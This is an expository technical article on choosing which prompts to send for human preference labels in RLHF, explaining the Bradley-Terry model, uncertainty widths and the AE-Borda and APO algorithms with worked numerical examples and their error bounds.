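# Choosing Prompts for Preference Labels by Uncertainty in Reward Differences

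## The problem of choosing which prompts to label

Preference-based training adapts a language model to human judgment. A developer has the model write several responses to a prompt and asks a person which of two is better; the answer is a preference label. The developer uses many labels to fit a reward model, a function that assigns higher numbers to responses people prefer, and then trains the language model towards responses with high numbers. The trained model is called a policy, meaning a rule that turns a prompt into a response, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to many kinds of instructions, and its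 labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that a model can write more responses cheaply, whereas each label takes a person's time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the cost and operational complexity of collection among the main challenges of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to label data. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons from a filtered pool of 123,169 posts, so even if every comparison used a different post, nearly half the posts have no label in the released data.

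Developers therefore have to choose which prompts to send to labelers. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that most practical implementations draw them uniformly at random from a given pool. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) describes the same practice and adds that the pool is meant to resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Developers do prepare the pool. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, removed near-duplicate prompts, allowed at most 200 per user and filtered out personal information. None of these steps selects prompts by how informative their labels would be.

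The developer controls the prompts during labeling, so drawing them uniformly is a choice. Any prompt in the pool can go to the labelers, and more than once. This control ends when the model goes into use and users supply the prompts. The responses shown to labelers also need not be good. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) observe in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that asking a labeler to rate two bad completions harms nobody. A recommender system that learns from its customers has to give them good recommendations while it learns, but here only the final policy matters, so the developer can spend the whole label budget on gathering information.

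The labelling protocol in the theory starts with a prompt pool of N prompts, each with a set of possible responses, and a label budget of T labels. In round t, the algorithm selects a prompt x_t and two responses a_t and a′_t, and receives y_t = 1 if the labeler prefers a_t and y_t = 0 otherwise. After T rounds, it returns a policy π_T. The baseline is uniform prompt sampling, which draws each x_t from the pool with equal probability. Scheid and colleagues put both T and N between 1,000 and 100,000 in the usual datasets.

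Some algorithms wait for each label before choosing the next prompt, and others choose all T comparisons in advance. Waiting gives the algorithm more information, but it fits awkwardly with how labelling teams work. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons out in large batches, and Scheid and colleagues consider it impractical to wait for single labels.

### What a label reveals about the reward

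Nearly all of the theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a response with the higher reward wins more often, but not always:

P(y = 1 | x, a, a′) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′)), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

Here r is the true reward and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Because the formula depends only on this difference, adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change the label probabilities, so we cannot infer the absolute level of the reward from labels. The absolute level is also unnecessary for the policy, which only has to pick among responses to one prompt.

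Preference labels certainly contain some noise. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a set of comparisons, and labelers agreed with researchers on 77%. The Bradley-Terry model attributes all such disagreement to small differences in reward, as if a single noisy judge had given every label.

The second standard assumption is a linear reward, r(x,a) = φ(x,a)·θ*. The vector φ(x,a) holds d known features of the prompt and response together, and θ* holds d unknown weights and has norm at most S. In practice, the features come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and θ* is the weight vector of a new last layer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) adopt this simplification in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, but note that the InstructGPT team let the features change during reward training.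 Mehta and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for much the same reason.

With a linear reward, everything about a comparison that bears on its label sits in one vector, the feature difference

z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′),

and the probability that a wins is σ(z·θ*). If two responses have almost the same features, z is close to zero and the label is close to a coin flip whatever θ* may be. Scheid and colleagues use this to explain why an algorithm should not simply compare the best responses it knows of. Two excellent responses that resemble each other give labels of very little value, and pitting a weaker but different response against one of them teaches more.

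To estimate θ*, the developer looks for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. This maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ minimizes the log-loss

L(θ) = −Σ_s [ y_s log σ(z_s·θ) + (1 − y_s) log(1 − σ(z_s·θ)) ]

over vectors θ of norm at most S. The function is convex, so standard methods find the minimum. Scheid and colleagues add a penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2, drop the limit on the norm for this step, and derive the condition that the estimate then satisfies:

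Σ_s (y_s − σ(z_s·θ̂)) z_s = λθ̂.

Each bracket is a prediction error, the label minus its predicted probability, multiplied by that comparison's feature difference. At the estimate, these products sum to nearly zero in every direction. Stiennon and colleagues minimized the same log-loss, but with a neural network instead of the linear function.

### Information matrices and width

How far off can the estimate be about a particular pair of responses? That depends on which comparisons the labelers have already made, and an information matrix keeps the record. The unweighted version is

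V = λI + Σ_s z_s z_sᵀ.

For any unit vector u, the number uᵀVu equals λ plus the sum of (u·z_s)² over past comparisons, so it measures how much past labelling has pointed along u. The weighted version is

H = λI + Σ_s σ′(z_s·θ̂) z_s z_sᵀ.

The weight σ′(w) = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when the two responses have equal reward and about 0.018 when the reward difference is 4, so a comparison with a nearly certain winner adds about a fourteenth as much to H as an even one with the same z. The matrix H is also the curvature of the penalized log-loss, so in directions where H is large, a small move of θ away from θ̂ makes the observed labels improbable. A constant κ, the largest possible value of 1/σ′, converts statements about V into statements about H, but it makes the error bounds looser.

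The true weights lie, with high probability, in a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate:

(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ* − θ̂) ≤ β².

Das and colleagues prove this with a radius β that, for fixed S, grows roughly as √(d log t) after t labels. The ellipsoid is longest in the directions that past comparisons cover least. Zhu and colleagues have a similar bound that uses the average of the zzᵀ terms instead of their sum, so the error falls as √(d/n) for n labels. But this error is measured only along the directions in the data, and a policy can go wrong along the others. They also construct problems where the policy that follows the maximum-likelihood estimate loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large n becomes.

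The width of a comparison is

w(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

The true reward difference z·θ* lies within β·w(z) of the estimated difference z·θ̂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The radius β is the same for all comparisons at a given moment, so the comparison with the largest width w(z) has the least certain reward difference. The algorithms choose prompts by this width. Some use V instead of H, which makes the width independent of the labels, so they can plan every comparison in advance by optimal design.

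A picture in two dimensions shows how prompts share information. Suppose there are three prompts with two responses each, and the feature differences are

- z = (1, 0) for prompt A,
- z = (0.8, 0.6) for prompt B,
- z = (0, 1) for prompt C.

With λ = 1, V is the identity matrix before any labels are collected, so the ellipsoid is a circle and each of the three widths is 1. If labelers then judge prompt A nine times, V becomes the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and the circle becomes an ellipse that is narrow from left to right and as tall as before. The width of prompt A drops to 0.32. The width of prompt C stays at 1 because its arrow points straight up, and the labels gave no information about that direction. The width of prompt B drops to 0.65, even though it has no labels, because its arrow points mostly to the right.

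A tenth label on A would barely reduce its width. If that label goes to C, the width of C falls to 0.71 and that of B to 0.49. If it goes to B, the width of C is still 0.86. In general, one new label on a comparison of width w reduces its squared width from w² to w²/(1 + w²), which is a large reduction when w is large and a tiny one when w is small. Labeling z also reduces the width of any other comparison u for which uᵀV⁻¹z is not zero.

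Labels on one prompt give information about other prompts only through shared features. If every prompt-response pair had its own private feature, d would equal the number of pairs, and labels on one prompt would reveal nothing about any other. An algorithm could then choose only how widely to spread its labels. When there are many prompts but only a few informative features, labels on a few well-chosen prompts can in principle determine which responses are preferred on the rest.

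### The worst prompt and the average prompt

A policy that follows an imperfect reward estimate will pick an inferior response to some prompts, and there are two common ways of adding up the damage. The worst-prompt gap is the loss on the prompt where the policy loses most:

max over x of [ max over a of r(x,a) − r(x, π_T(x)) ].

The average gap replaces the first maximum with an expectation over prompts drawn from a stated distribution. Zhu and colleagues define their gap this way.

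The two can disagree about which of two policies is better. In an example with three prompts and two responses to each, the better response beats the worse one by 0.3 in reward on prompts 1 and 2, and by 0.5 on prompt 3. Policy F picks the worse response on prompts 1 and 2, and policy G picks it only on prompt 3.

| | Loss on prompt 1 | Loss on prompt 2 | Loss on prompt 3 | Worst-prompt gap | Average gap (equal weights) |
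|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy F | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Policy G | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

F does better on the worst prompt and G does better on average, but the average depends on how the prompts are weighted. If half of all users send prompt 3 and a quarter send each of the others, the average gaps become 0.15 for F and 0.25 for G, so F does better on both measures.

A bound on the worst-prompt gap is stronger than a bound on the average gap, because the average under any distribution can't exceed the maximum. The average can be small even when the gap on one prompt is large. In a pool of 10,000 equally likely prompts, an average gap of 0.0001 could mean a gap of a full point on one prompt and none on the rest. That prompt probably deserves the attention if it is a question about a drug overdose. If it is garbled text that slipped into the pool, a developer might reasonably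 prefer to label other prompts, and the worst-prompt gap doesn't account for that preference.

The theorems for the prompt-choosing algorithms bound the worst-prompt gap. Das and colleagues use this measure, as do Scheid and colleagues, who call it simple regret, and Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. Han and colleagues are a recent exception. They allocate labels over pairs of responses jointly across all prompts, but they score the policy by its expected reward over prompts, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Any comparison with uniform sampling depends on which gap a result uses, because a prompt that uniform sampling is likely to miss in a large pool has little weight in a uniform average but may determine the maximum by itself.

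### From fusion reactors to pairs of responses

Researchers chose which situations to learn from before anyone applied the idea to language models. *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization* (Char, Chung and colleagues, 2019) was motivated by the tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The best control settings depend on the state of the plasma. Experimenters can't choose that state on the real machine, but they can in a simulator, and some states are much harder to control than others. So the algorithm has to choose both a state, which the paper calls a context, and a setting to try. It draws a random reward function that is consistent with the data so far, treats it as true, and runs the next experiment in the context where that function predicts the largest improvement. The paper cites several earlier methods that also choose contexts.

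Their objective is a weighted sum of rewards over contexts, so it measures an average gap, although Mehta and colleagues later cited the paper for the worst-case criterion. *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) provides the guarantee that holds uniformly over contexts. Its algorithm computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the value of every action. It goes to the state with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound, and there it tries the action with the highest upper bound. The rule concentrates on uncertainty about the best action because the value of a plainly bad action doesn't need to be known precisely.

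When Li and colleagues apply the method to the problem Char and colleagues studied, the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically with the number of contexts, apart from a term for the complexity of the reward function. Char and colleagues' earlier bound grows with the cube of the number of contexts, though they suspected their proof was loose.

The experiments of Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much performance one gives up for the uniform guarantee. On a cart-pole task, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, their algorithm scored 15.2 from the usual starting positions, while a standard deep reinforcement learning method trained from those positions scored 19.3. From shifted starting positions, their algorithm scored 16.8 and the standard method scored 15.3. Choosing states at random scored 13.6 from the usual positions and 12.9 from the shifted ones.

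Early experiments showed that choosing contexts does not always help. On a benchmark with 16 contexts, Char and colleagues found that a rival method, which always chose the context with the greatest expected improvement, ran almost all its experiments in three of them and did significantly worse than methods that spread their experiments evenly. Their own algorithm only matched the even spread. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that none of the sophisticated methods beat taking the contexts in turn. Char and colleagues explain that an algorithm that relies on a model of the reward can do more harm than good if the model is wrong about which contexts are hard.

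In both of these papers, an experiment returns a numerical reward for one action, which labelers don't provide. In 2023 Mehta and colleagues extended the setting to pairwise feedback, with prompts as contexts and responses as actions. The algorithm must then pick two responses for every prompt it selects, and a poor choice of either can make the label of little use.

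## AE-Borda, which compares an optimistic response with a random one

Mehta and colleagues presented their algorithm at a workshop in July 2023 as Borda-AE. In December, Mehta, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Active Exploration*, renamed it AE-Borda and added experiments with language models. Later versions of the paper are titled *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*. The algorithm chooses a prompt and one response, then picks the second response at random. Because the second response is random, each label is a noisy measurement of a single number that belongs to the first response, and the rule that Li and colleagues built for numerical rewards applies almost unchanged.

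### The Borda function

The contextual Borda function is the chance that a response beats a uniformly random response to the same prompt:

g(x,a) = E[σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′))], with a′ uniform over the responses to x.

Suppose prompt B has three responses, B1, B2 and B3, with rewards 1.2, 1.0 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B1 beats B2 55% of the time, B3 77% of the time, and itself 50% of the time. Averaging these three probabilities gives B1 a Borda value of 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.56 for B2 and 0.33 for B3. Borda values always rank responses in the same order as their rewards, because σ is increasing. So an algorithm that finds the response with the highest Borda value for every prompt has found the best policy.

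*Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits* (Xu, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) defined the function for problems without prompts. Xu and colleagues wanted to use standard regression, which needs numerical data, and there is no closed formula for exactly updating beliefs about a reward from comparisons. When the opponent is random, the label y_t equals g(x_t,a_t) plus noise that averages zero, so regression on the labels estimates g directly. They also note that people can contradict themselves, preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The chance of beating a random opponent is still defined in that case, even though no reward function fits the answers.

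In exchange for this convenience, the method discards information about the second response. The regression uses only the prompt, the first response and the label, so a win over B1 counts exactly as much as a win over B3.

### One round of the algorithm

AE-Borda begins with a small number of labels on random prompts and responses. After that, each round has four steps.

1. Estimate the Borda function from all labels so far, and compute an upper bound u_t(x,a) and a lower bound ℓ_t(x,a) for every prompt and response.
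2. For each prompt, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. Select the prompt x_t where these two numbers are furthest apart.
3. At that prompt, select the response a_t with the highest upper bound. This is the optimistic response, the one that could be best if the estimates erred in its favor.
4. Draw the opponent a′_t uniformly from the responses to x_t, and ask the labeler which of the two is better.

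The estimate in step 1 comes from kernel ridge regression. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two prompt-response pairs are, and it defines a space of functions that vary smoothly with that similarity, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in the space has a norm, which is larger for functions with bigger or sharper swings. The regression picks the function μ in the space that minimizes

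Σ_s (μ(x_s,a_s) − y_s)² + λ‖μ‖².

The solution has a closed form. If K is the matrix of similarities between past queries, k_t(x,a) the vector of similarities between (x,a) and those queries, and y the vector of labels, then

μ_t(x,a) = k_t(x,a)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

s_t(x,a)² = k((x,a),(x,a)) − k_t(x,a)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k_t(x,a).

The bounds are μ_t ± β_t s_t, where the multiplier β_t grows slowly with the number of labels. With the linear kernel φ(x,a)·φ(x′,a′), this is ordinary ridge regression, and s_t² equals λφᵀ(λI + Σ_s φ_sφ_sᵀ)⁻¹φ. This is λ times a squared width, computed from the response's own features φ instead of the feature difference z. AE-Borda therefore tracks uncertainty about single responses rather than pairs.

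After T labels, the policy picks, for each prompt, the response with the highest lower bound on its Borda value from any round. This choice is pessimistic because a response is picked only if the labels were enough, at some point, to guarantee it a good Borda value.

A round is easy to compute by hand when every response has its own feature. With λ = 1, the estimate for a response with n labels is then its number of wins divided by n + 1, and s_t is 1/√(n + 1). The table uses β_t = 1, which is smaller than the theorem requires but keeps the numbers simple.

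| Response | Labels | Wins | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 399 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 399 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 15 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 99 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| B2 | 24 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| B3 | 99 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

For prompt A, the highest upper bound is 0.75 and the highest lower bound is 0.65, a difference of 0.10. For prompt B, they are 0.76 and 0.52, a difference of 0.24, so the algorithm selects prompt B. The optimistic response is B2, even though B1 has the higher estimate. If B2 loses its comparison, its interval becomes 0.34 to 0.73 and the difference for prompt B falls to 0.21. If B2 wins, its interval becomes 0.38 to 0.77 and the difference rises to 0.25, so a single label can make a prompt look slightly more uncertain.

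A3 has the widest interval in the table, so a rule that chose the widest interval would query it. AE-Borda doesn't, because A3's upper bound of 0.50 is below A1's lower bound of 0.65, so neither of A3's bounds is used to compute prompt A's difference. Another label on A3 would leave that difference at 0.10 whichever way the label came out. AE-Borda would query A3 only if A3's upper bound rose above 0.75.

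### What the random opponent costs

Once the algorithm has settled on B2, the useful comparison is with B1, the only other strong candidate. The random draw produces B1 a third of the time. It produces B3, which B2 usually beats, another third of the time, and B2 itself the rest of the time.

With real language models the odds are much worse, because most strings of words are nonsense. Mehta and colleagues conceded this in the workshop paper, where they called the Borda function "a blunt tool" and expected labels against gibberish to be of little use. Das and colleagues make the same criticism. For example, if two good responses have rewards 5.2 and 5.0, and nearly every random opponent has reward 0, the good responses win 99.45% and 99.33% of their comparisons. Each response needs about 8,300 labels before the difference between those percentages is as large as one standard error. Comparing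 the two responses directly gives the same precision after about 100 labels.

The version for language models avoids the worst of this problem by drawing opponents from the model's own responses, but the theorem assumes they are drawn uniformly.

### The theorem

Theorem 4.3 bounds the worst-prompt gap of the final policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

(L₁/√T) · (B + Γ_T √log(1/δ)).

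Here B is an upper limit on the norms of the reward and the Borda function, and L₁ is a constant that converts a shortfall in Borda value into a shortfall in reward. If the unknown function is treated as a random draw from a Gaussian process with kernel k, the maximum information gain Γ_T is the largest mutual information between the function's values at T points and noisy measurements there, over all choices of those points.

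For the linear kernel, the mutual information is ½ log det(I + η⁻² Σ_s φ_sφ_sᵀ), where η is the standard deviation of the noise. With feature vectors of length at most 1, that is no more than (d/2) log(1 + T/(dη²)), because T measurements have only d directions to share among them. So Γ_T is of order d log T, and for fixed δ and B the gap is of order

L₁ d log T / √T.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts N, so it is the same for a pool of a million prompts as for a pool of a hundred, as long as the features have the same dimension.

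Other kernels allow more flexible functions and have a larger Γ_T. For the squared-exponential kernel, whose similarity falls with distance like a bell curve, Γ_T is of order (log T)^(d+1), where d is now the number of input dimensions. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, Γ_T grows as a power of T. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, point out that Γ_T can grow faster than √T, in which case a bound proportional to Γ_T/√T never shrinks.

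Das and colleagues later proved that a gap of order d/√T is unavoidable when the responses form a d-dimensional hypercube. AE-Borda's linear rate has the same dependence on d and T up to a logarithmic factor, but the problems used in that proof may not satisfy AE-Borda's assumptions.

The proof follows one prompt x through a chain of inequalities.

1. The reward lost at x is at most L₁ times the Borda value lost there.
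2. All the intervals are valid at once with probability 1 − δ. The policy picks the highest lower bound from any round, so in every round t the Borda value lost is at most max_a u_t(x,a) − max_a ℓ_t(x,a).
3. The algorithm selected the prompt x_t where this difference was largest, so the difference at x is no larger than the one at x_t.
4. The optimistic response a_t has the highest upper bound at x_t, so the difference there is no larger than the length of its own interval, 2β_t s_t(x_t,a_t).
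5. A bound that holds in every round also holds for the average round. The squares of s_t(x_t,a_t) add up to at most a constant times Γ_T, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average interval length by a constant times β_T √(Γ_T/T).

Since β_T is about 2B + √(2Γ_T), the last product contains a term B√Γ_T where the theorem has only B. For fixed B, this doesn't change the linear rate, because √Γ_T is smaller than Γ_T.

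The proof uses the choice of prompts only at step 3. If AE-Borda sampled x_t uniformly from the pool instead, the difference at x_t could be much smaller than the difference at the worst prompt, and the bound on the worst-prompt gap would fail. The expected difference at a uniformly sampled prompt equals the average difference over the pool, so the remaining steps would still bound the expected average gap at the same rate. In this proof, choosing prompts therefore gives a guarantee for the worst prompt but doesn't improve the rate for the average gap.

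### The constant L₁

The theorem's second assumption is that some constant L₁ satisfies

max_a r(x,a) − r(x,a′) ≤ L₁ · (max_a g(x,a) − g(x,a′))

for every prompt x and response a′. For prompt B in the example, a reward difference of 0.2 between B1 and B2 corresponds to a Borda difference of 0.046, so L₁ must be at least 4.4. It can never be below 4, because the slope of σ is at most 1/4.

Mehta and colleagues state that the assumption holds for the logistic function, but Xu and colleagues add a necessary condition, that the reward is bounded. The slope of σ tends to zero at the extremes, so with unbounded rewards a large difference in reward could barely change the Borda value. When the kernel is bounded, the limit B on the norm of the reward also bounds the reward itself, so the assumption holds for some L₁, though L₁ may be enormous. In general the proof can use κ, the largest value of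 1/σ′, as L₁. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives κ ≈ e^(2S) for rewards between −S and S, and Kayal and colleagues put it above 22,028 for rewards between −5 and 5.

L₁ is often far smaller than κ, because it depends on an average over opponents, while κ depends on the single most lopsided comparison. In the example with gibberish opponents, however, L₁ must be at least 166. The number of labels needed for a given bound grows with the square of L₁, so raising L₁ from 4.4 to 166 multiplies that number by about 1,400. This large constant in the theorem reflects the same waste from random opponents that the earlier calculation found in a single comparison.

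### Does the Borda function lie in the same space as the reward?

The first assumption is more troublesome. It requires both the reward r and the Borda function g to belong to the kernel's function space with norm at most B, while the standard assumption in this field covers only the reward. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger and explain that a limit on the norm of r doesn't easily give one on the norm of g. Kayal and colleagues call assumptions of this kind strong and say that they in effect reduce the problem to ordinary optimization with numerical feedback.

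Das and colleagues object that under the Bradley-Terry model the assumption fails in general for a linear reward. The reward is linear in φ(x,a), but the Borda function is not, because it passes reward differences through σ and averages the results.

Responses with the same features can have different Borda values, so the failure is worse than a slight curve that a straight line could approximate. Suppose the only feature is the reward. Prompt C has responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and prompt D has responses with rewards 1, 2 and 2. The first response to C and the first response to D both have reward 1, and so the same feature, but their Borda values are 0.65 and 0.35 because they face different opponents. No function of the feature, linear or otherwise, can give both values. An algorithm that uses labels from one prompt to predict Borda values at another would make errors here.

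Das and colleagues mention one case in which the assumption does hold for a linear kernel, when every prompt-response pair has its own separate feature, as in the table above. But a pool of 10,000 prompts with four responses each then has d = 40,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only when T exceeds d², which is 1.6 billion labels, or 40,000 for every response in the pool.

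A kernel that compares prompts as well as responses can distinguish C from D, so the assumption is more plausible for a flexible kernel such as the squared-exponential. The linear rate, which is the natural one to compare with the rest of the theory, is therefore the least well supported.

Mehta and colleagues tested the assumption numerically in Appendix C. For each of several input sizes, they sampled 1,000 random reward functions, estimated the Borda function of each, and approximated both norms from 1,000 points. The Borda function had the smaller norm in 89% of cases with one prompt dimension and one response dimension, and in every case in the four settings with more dimensions, up to ten for each. With no prompt and one response dimension, it had the smaller norm in only 16% of cases.

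These figures are mildly reassuring about the size of B, but they don't show whether g belongs to the space. Any values at finitely many distinct points have a finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel, so a calculation from 1,000 points can't detect a function that lies outside the space. One would also expect a smaller norm from a function confined to values between 0 and 1 when rewards range more widely. And because the rewards were sampled from a flexible kernel, the figures don't test the linear case that Das and colleagues criticize.

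One way to avoid the assumption is to fit reward differences directly, using log-loss instead of squared error. Kayal and colleagues do this with a kernel on pairs of responses, built so that the function r(a) − r(a′) has the same norm as r. They then need only a limit on the norm of r, and their algorithm can choose both responses by how uncertain the difference in their rewards is. Ben Yahmed and colleagues extend direct fitting to general classes of reward functions. Both papers look for a single best action, so neither has a pool of prompts to choose from.

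### The synthetic test

Mehta and colleagues ran the algorithm on ten random reward functions, each with a one-dimensional prompt and a one-dimensional response. Simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model. Every run began with 25 random comparisons and continued to 500 in total, under one of three methods:

- AE-Borda,
- UCB-Borda, which draws prompts uniformly but still picks the optimistic response,
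- Uniform-Borda, which draws both prompts and responses uniformly.

AE-Borda, UCB-Borda and Uniform-Borda all fitted the Borda function in the same way and ended with the same kind of pessimistic policy. Comparing AE-Borda with UCB-Borda therefore isolates the effect of choosing prompts. A comparison with Uniform-Borda alone would mix that effect with the benefit of choosing responses.

AE-Borda had the lowest loss on both of the paper's measures, the median and the maximum over prompts. Mehta and colleagues report the losses only as curves with bands of one standard error, so readers can rank the methods but can't estimate how many labels prompt selection saved. The low median is more surprising than the low maximum, because the algorithm directs its labels to the prompts where its uncertainty is greatest, and its theoretical advantage applies only to the worst prompt.

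The conditions favored methods that rely on a model of the reward, because the rewards came from a smooth random family and 500 labels cover a two-dimensional space densely. In the earlier experiments by Char and colleagues and Li and colleagues, where the model fit less well, spreading experiments evenly over contexts was hard to beat. The test also departed from the theorem. Its software fitted a Gaussian process classifier designed for yes-or-no data instead of ridge regression, and it used a Matérn kernel, for which the bound may not shrink at all.

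AE-Borda also needs each label before it can choose the next prompt. Mehta and colleagues saw this as a second obstacle to practical use, alongside the use of a random response, because training large models only makes sense with large batches of data.

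## Active Preference Optimization and its error bound

Active Preference Optimization (APO) fits reward differences directly, using log-loss, and chooses the prompt and both responses by width. Unlike AE-Borda, it does not compare a chosen response with a random one, and its theorem does not require the Borda function to lie in the same space as the reward. Das and colleagues first posted the algorithm in February 2024 and published it in 2025 at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. The full proof is in another version of the paper, *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024).

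### The selection rule

Each round of APO has four steps.

1. Compute θ̂_t, the maximum-likelihood estimate of norm at most S, from all labels so far. In the first round, θ̂_1 = 0.
2. Form the weighted information matrix H_t from past comparisons, using θ̂_t to compute the weights.
3. For each prompt, find the pair of responses with the largest width under H_t.
4. Select the prompt whose widest pair is the widest in the pool, and ask the labeler to compare that pair.

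After T labels, APO averages its estimates into θ̄ = (θ̂_1 + … + θ̂_T)/T. For each prompt, its policy picks the response with the highest φ(x,a)·θ̄.

Steps 3 and 4 find the widest comparison in the whole pool. With 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, this requires scoring 60,000 pairs. Before the first label, H is λI, so the rule first selects the pair with the longest feature difference, which may well come from an unusual prompt.

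The rule also doesn't depend on whether either response could be the best one, so APO tends to query responses like A3 in the AE-Borda example, which AE-Borda ignored. For this reason, some later algorithms compare only candidate responses.

### Three prompts by hand

The rule is easiest to follow with the unweighted matrix V, because the answers to the comparisons then make no difference to the widths. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix, and three prompts with two responses each have the feature differences

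- z₁ = (1, 0) for prompt A,
- z₂ = (0.8, 0.6) for prompt B,
- z₃ = (0, 0.5) for prompt C.

A and B start with equal widths. In a tie, the rule here takes the prompt that comes first in the list.

| Labels so far | Width of A | Width of B | Width of C | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| A once | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.50 | B |
| A once, B once | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.44 | A |
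| A 15 times, B 15 times | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | A |

The first label changes V to the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The squared width of B is then 0.8²/2 + 0.6² = 0.68, so its width is 0.82. A label on B then changes V to the matrix with rows (2.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36), which reduces the width of C from 0.50 to 0.44 because B's arrow points partly upwards.

A and B continue to alternate, and C gets its first label only in round 33. C's feature difference is short, so a given error in the weights causes a small error in its reward difference. Labels on B also provide most of the information needed to estimate that difference.

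Uniform prompt sampling would give each prompt about ten of the first 30 labels. With exactly ten each, the widths are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.21. Choosing prompts by uncertainty brings the largest width down to 0.24 with the same number of labels, and uniform sampling needs about 38 labels to reach that. Choosing prompts therefore saves about a fifth of the labels in this example. The saving is modest because uniform sampling already covers both directions fairly well.

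APO uses H, so its choices also depend on the predicted outcomes. Take two comparisons whose feature differences have length 1 and are at right angles, with estimated reward differences of 0 for the first and 4 for the second. A label on the second comparison adds only about a fourteenth as much to H as a label on the first. APO always queries the comparison with the larger width, which keeps the two widths roughly equal, so the second comparison gets about 14 labels for every label on the first.

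That allocation makes sense for measuring the size of both reward differences, but it looks wasteful for picking the better response, since the winner of the lopsided comparison is almost certain.

### What κ measures

The constant κ describes how lopsided the comparisons can get. It is the largest value of

1/σ′(z·θ) = e^(z·θ) + 2 + e^(−z·θ)

over all comparisons in the pool and all weights of norm at most S. Das and colleagues assume that each feature vector has length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2 and a reward difference is at most 2S. For S = 1 this gives κ of about 9.5. For S = 5 the largest reward difference is 10, and κ is about 22,000.

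When the reward difference is 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. The size of the difference can be estimated from labels only by how often the worse response wins. Someone who has seen one response win 100 times in a row can be confident that it is better, but can't tell whether the difference is 7 or 10.

κ is a maximum over every weight vector that the norm limit allows, so it can be enormous even if the true rewards in the pool are close together. APO doesn't need to know κ. It does need S, because S limits the estimate and sets the regularizer λ.

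### The theorem

The guarantee starts with a bound on the error of each estimate, which is Lemma 1 in the conference paper. The lemma sets λ = 1/(4S²(2 + 2S)²) and assumes that the coordinates of θ* sum to zero. The second condition resolves an ambiguity that arises when every response has its own feature, because adding the same number to every coordinate then changes no reward difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

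√((θ* − θ̂_t)ᵀH_t(θ* − θ̂_t)) ≤ β_t, where β_t = C·S^(3/2)·√(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ)).

C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem, and it may differ from one formula to the next.

The proof of the lemma begins with a result of Lee, Yun and Jun (2023), which limits how far the log-loss of the true weights can exceed the log-loss of the estimate. To turn this into a limit on the distance between θ* and θ̂_t, Das and colleagues need to know how curved the loss is along the line joining the two points. The curvature depends on σ′, which can shrink by a factor of e^c when the reward difference moves by c. If they assumed that much shrinkage everywhere on the line, β_t would grow exponentially with S. They instead average σ′ along the line and show that this average is at least σ′ at the estimate divided by a constant times (2 + c)², so β_t grows only as a power of S.

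Das and colleagues combine the lemma with the selection rule in Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-prompt gap of APO's policy is at most

C·S^(3/2)·√( [d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)] · log(1 + T/(λκd)) · κd/T ).

For fixed S and δ, the bound is of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors. Like AE-Borda's bound, it doesn't depend directly on the number of prompts.

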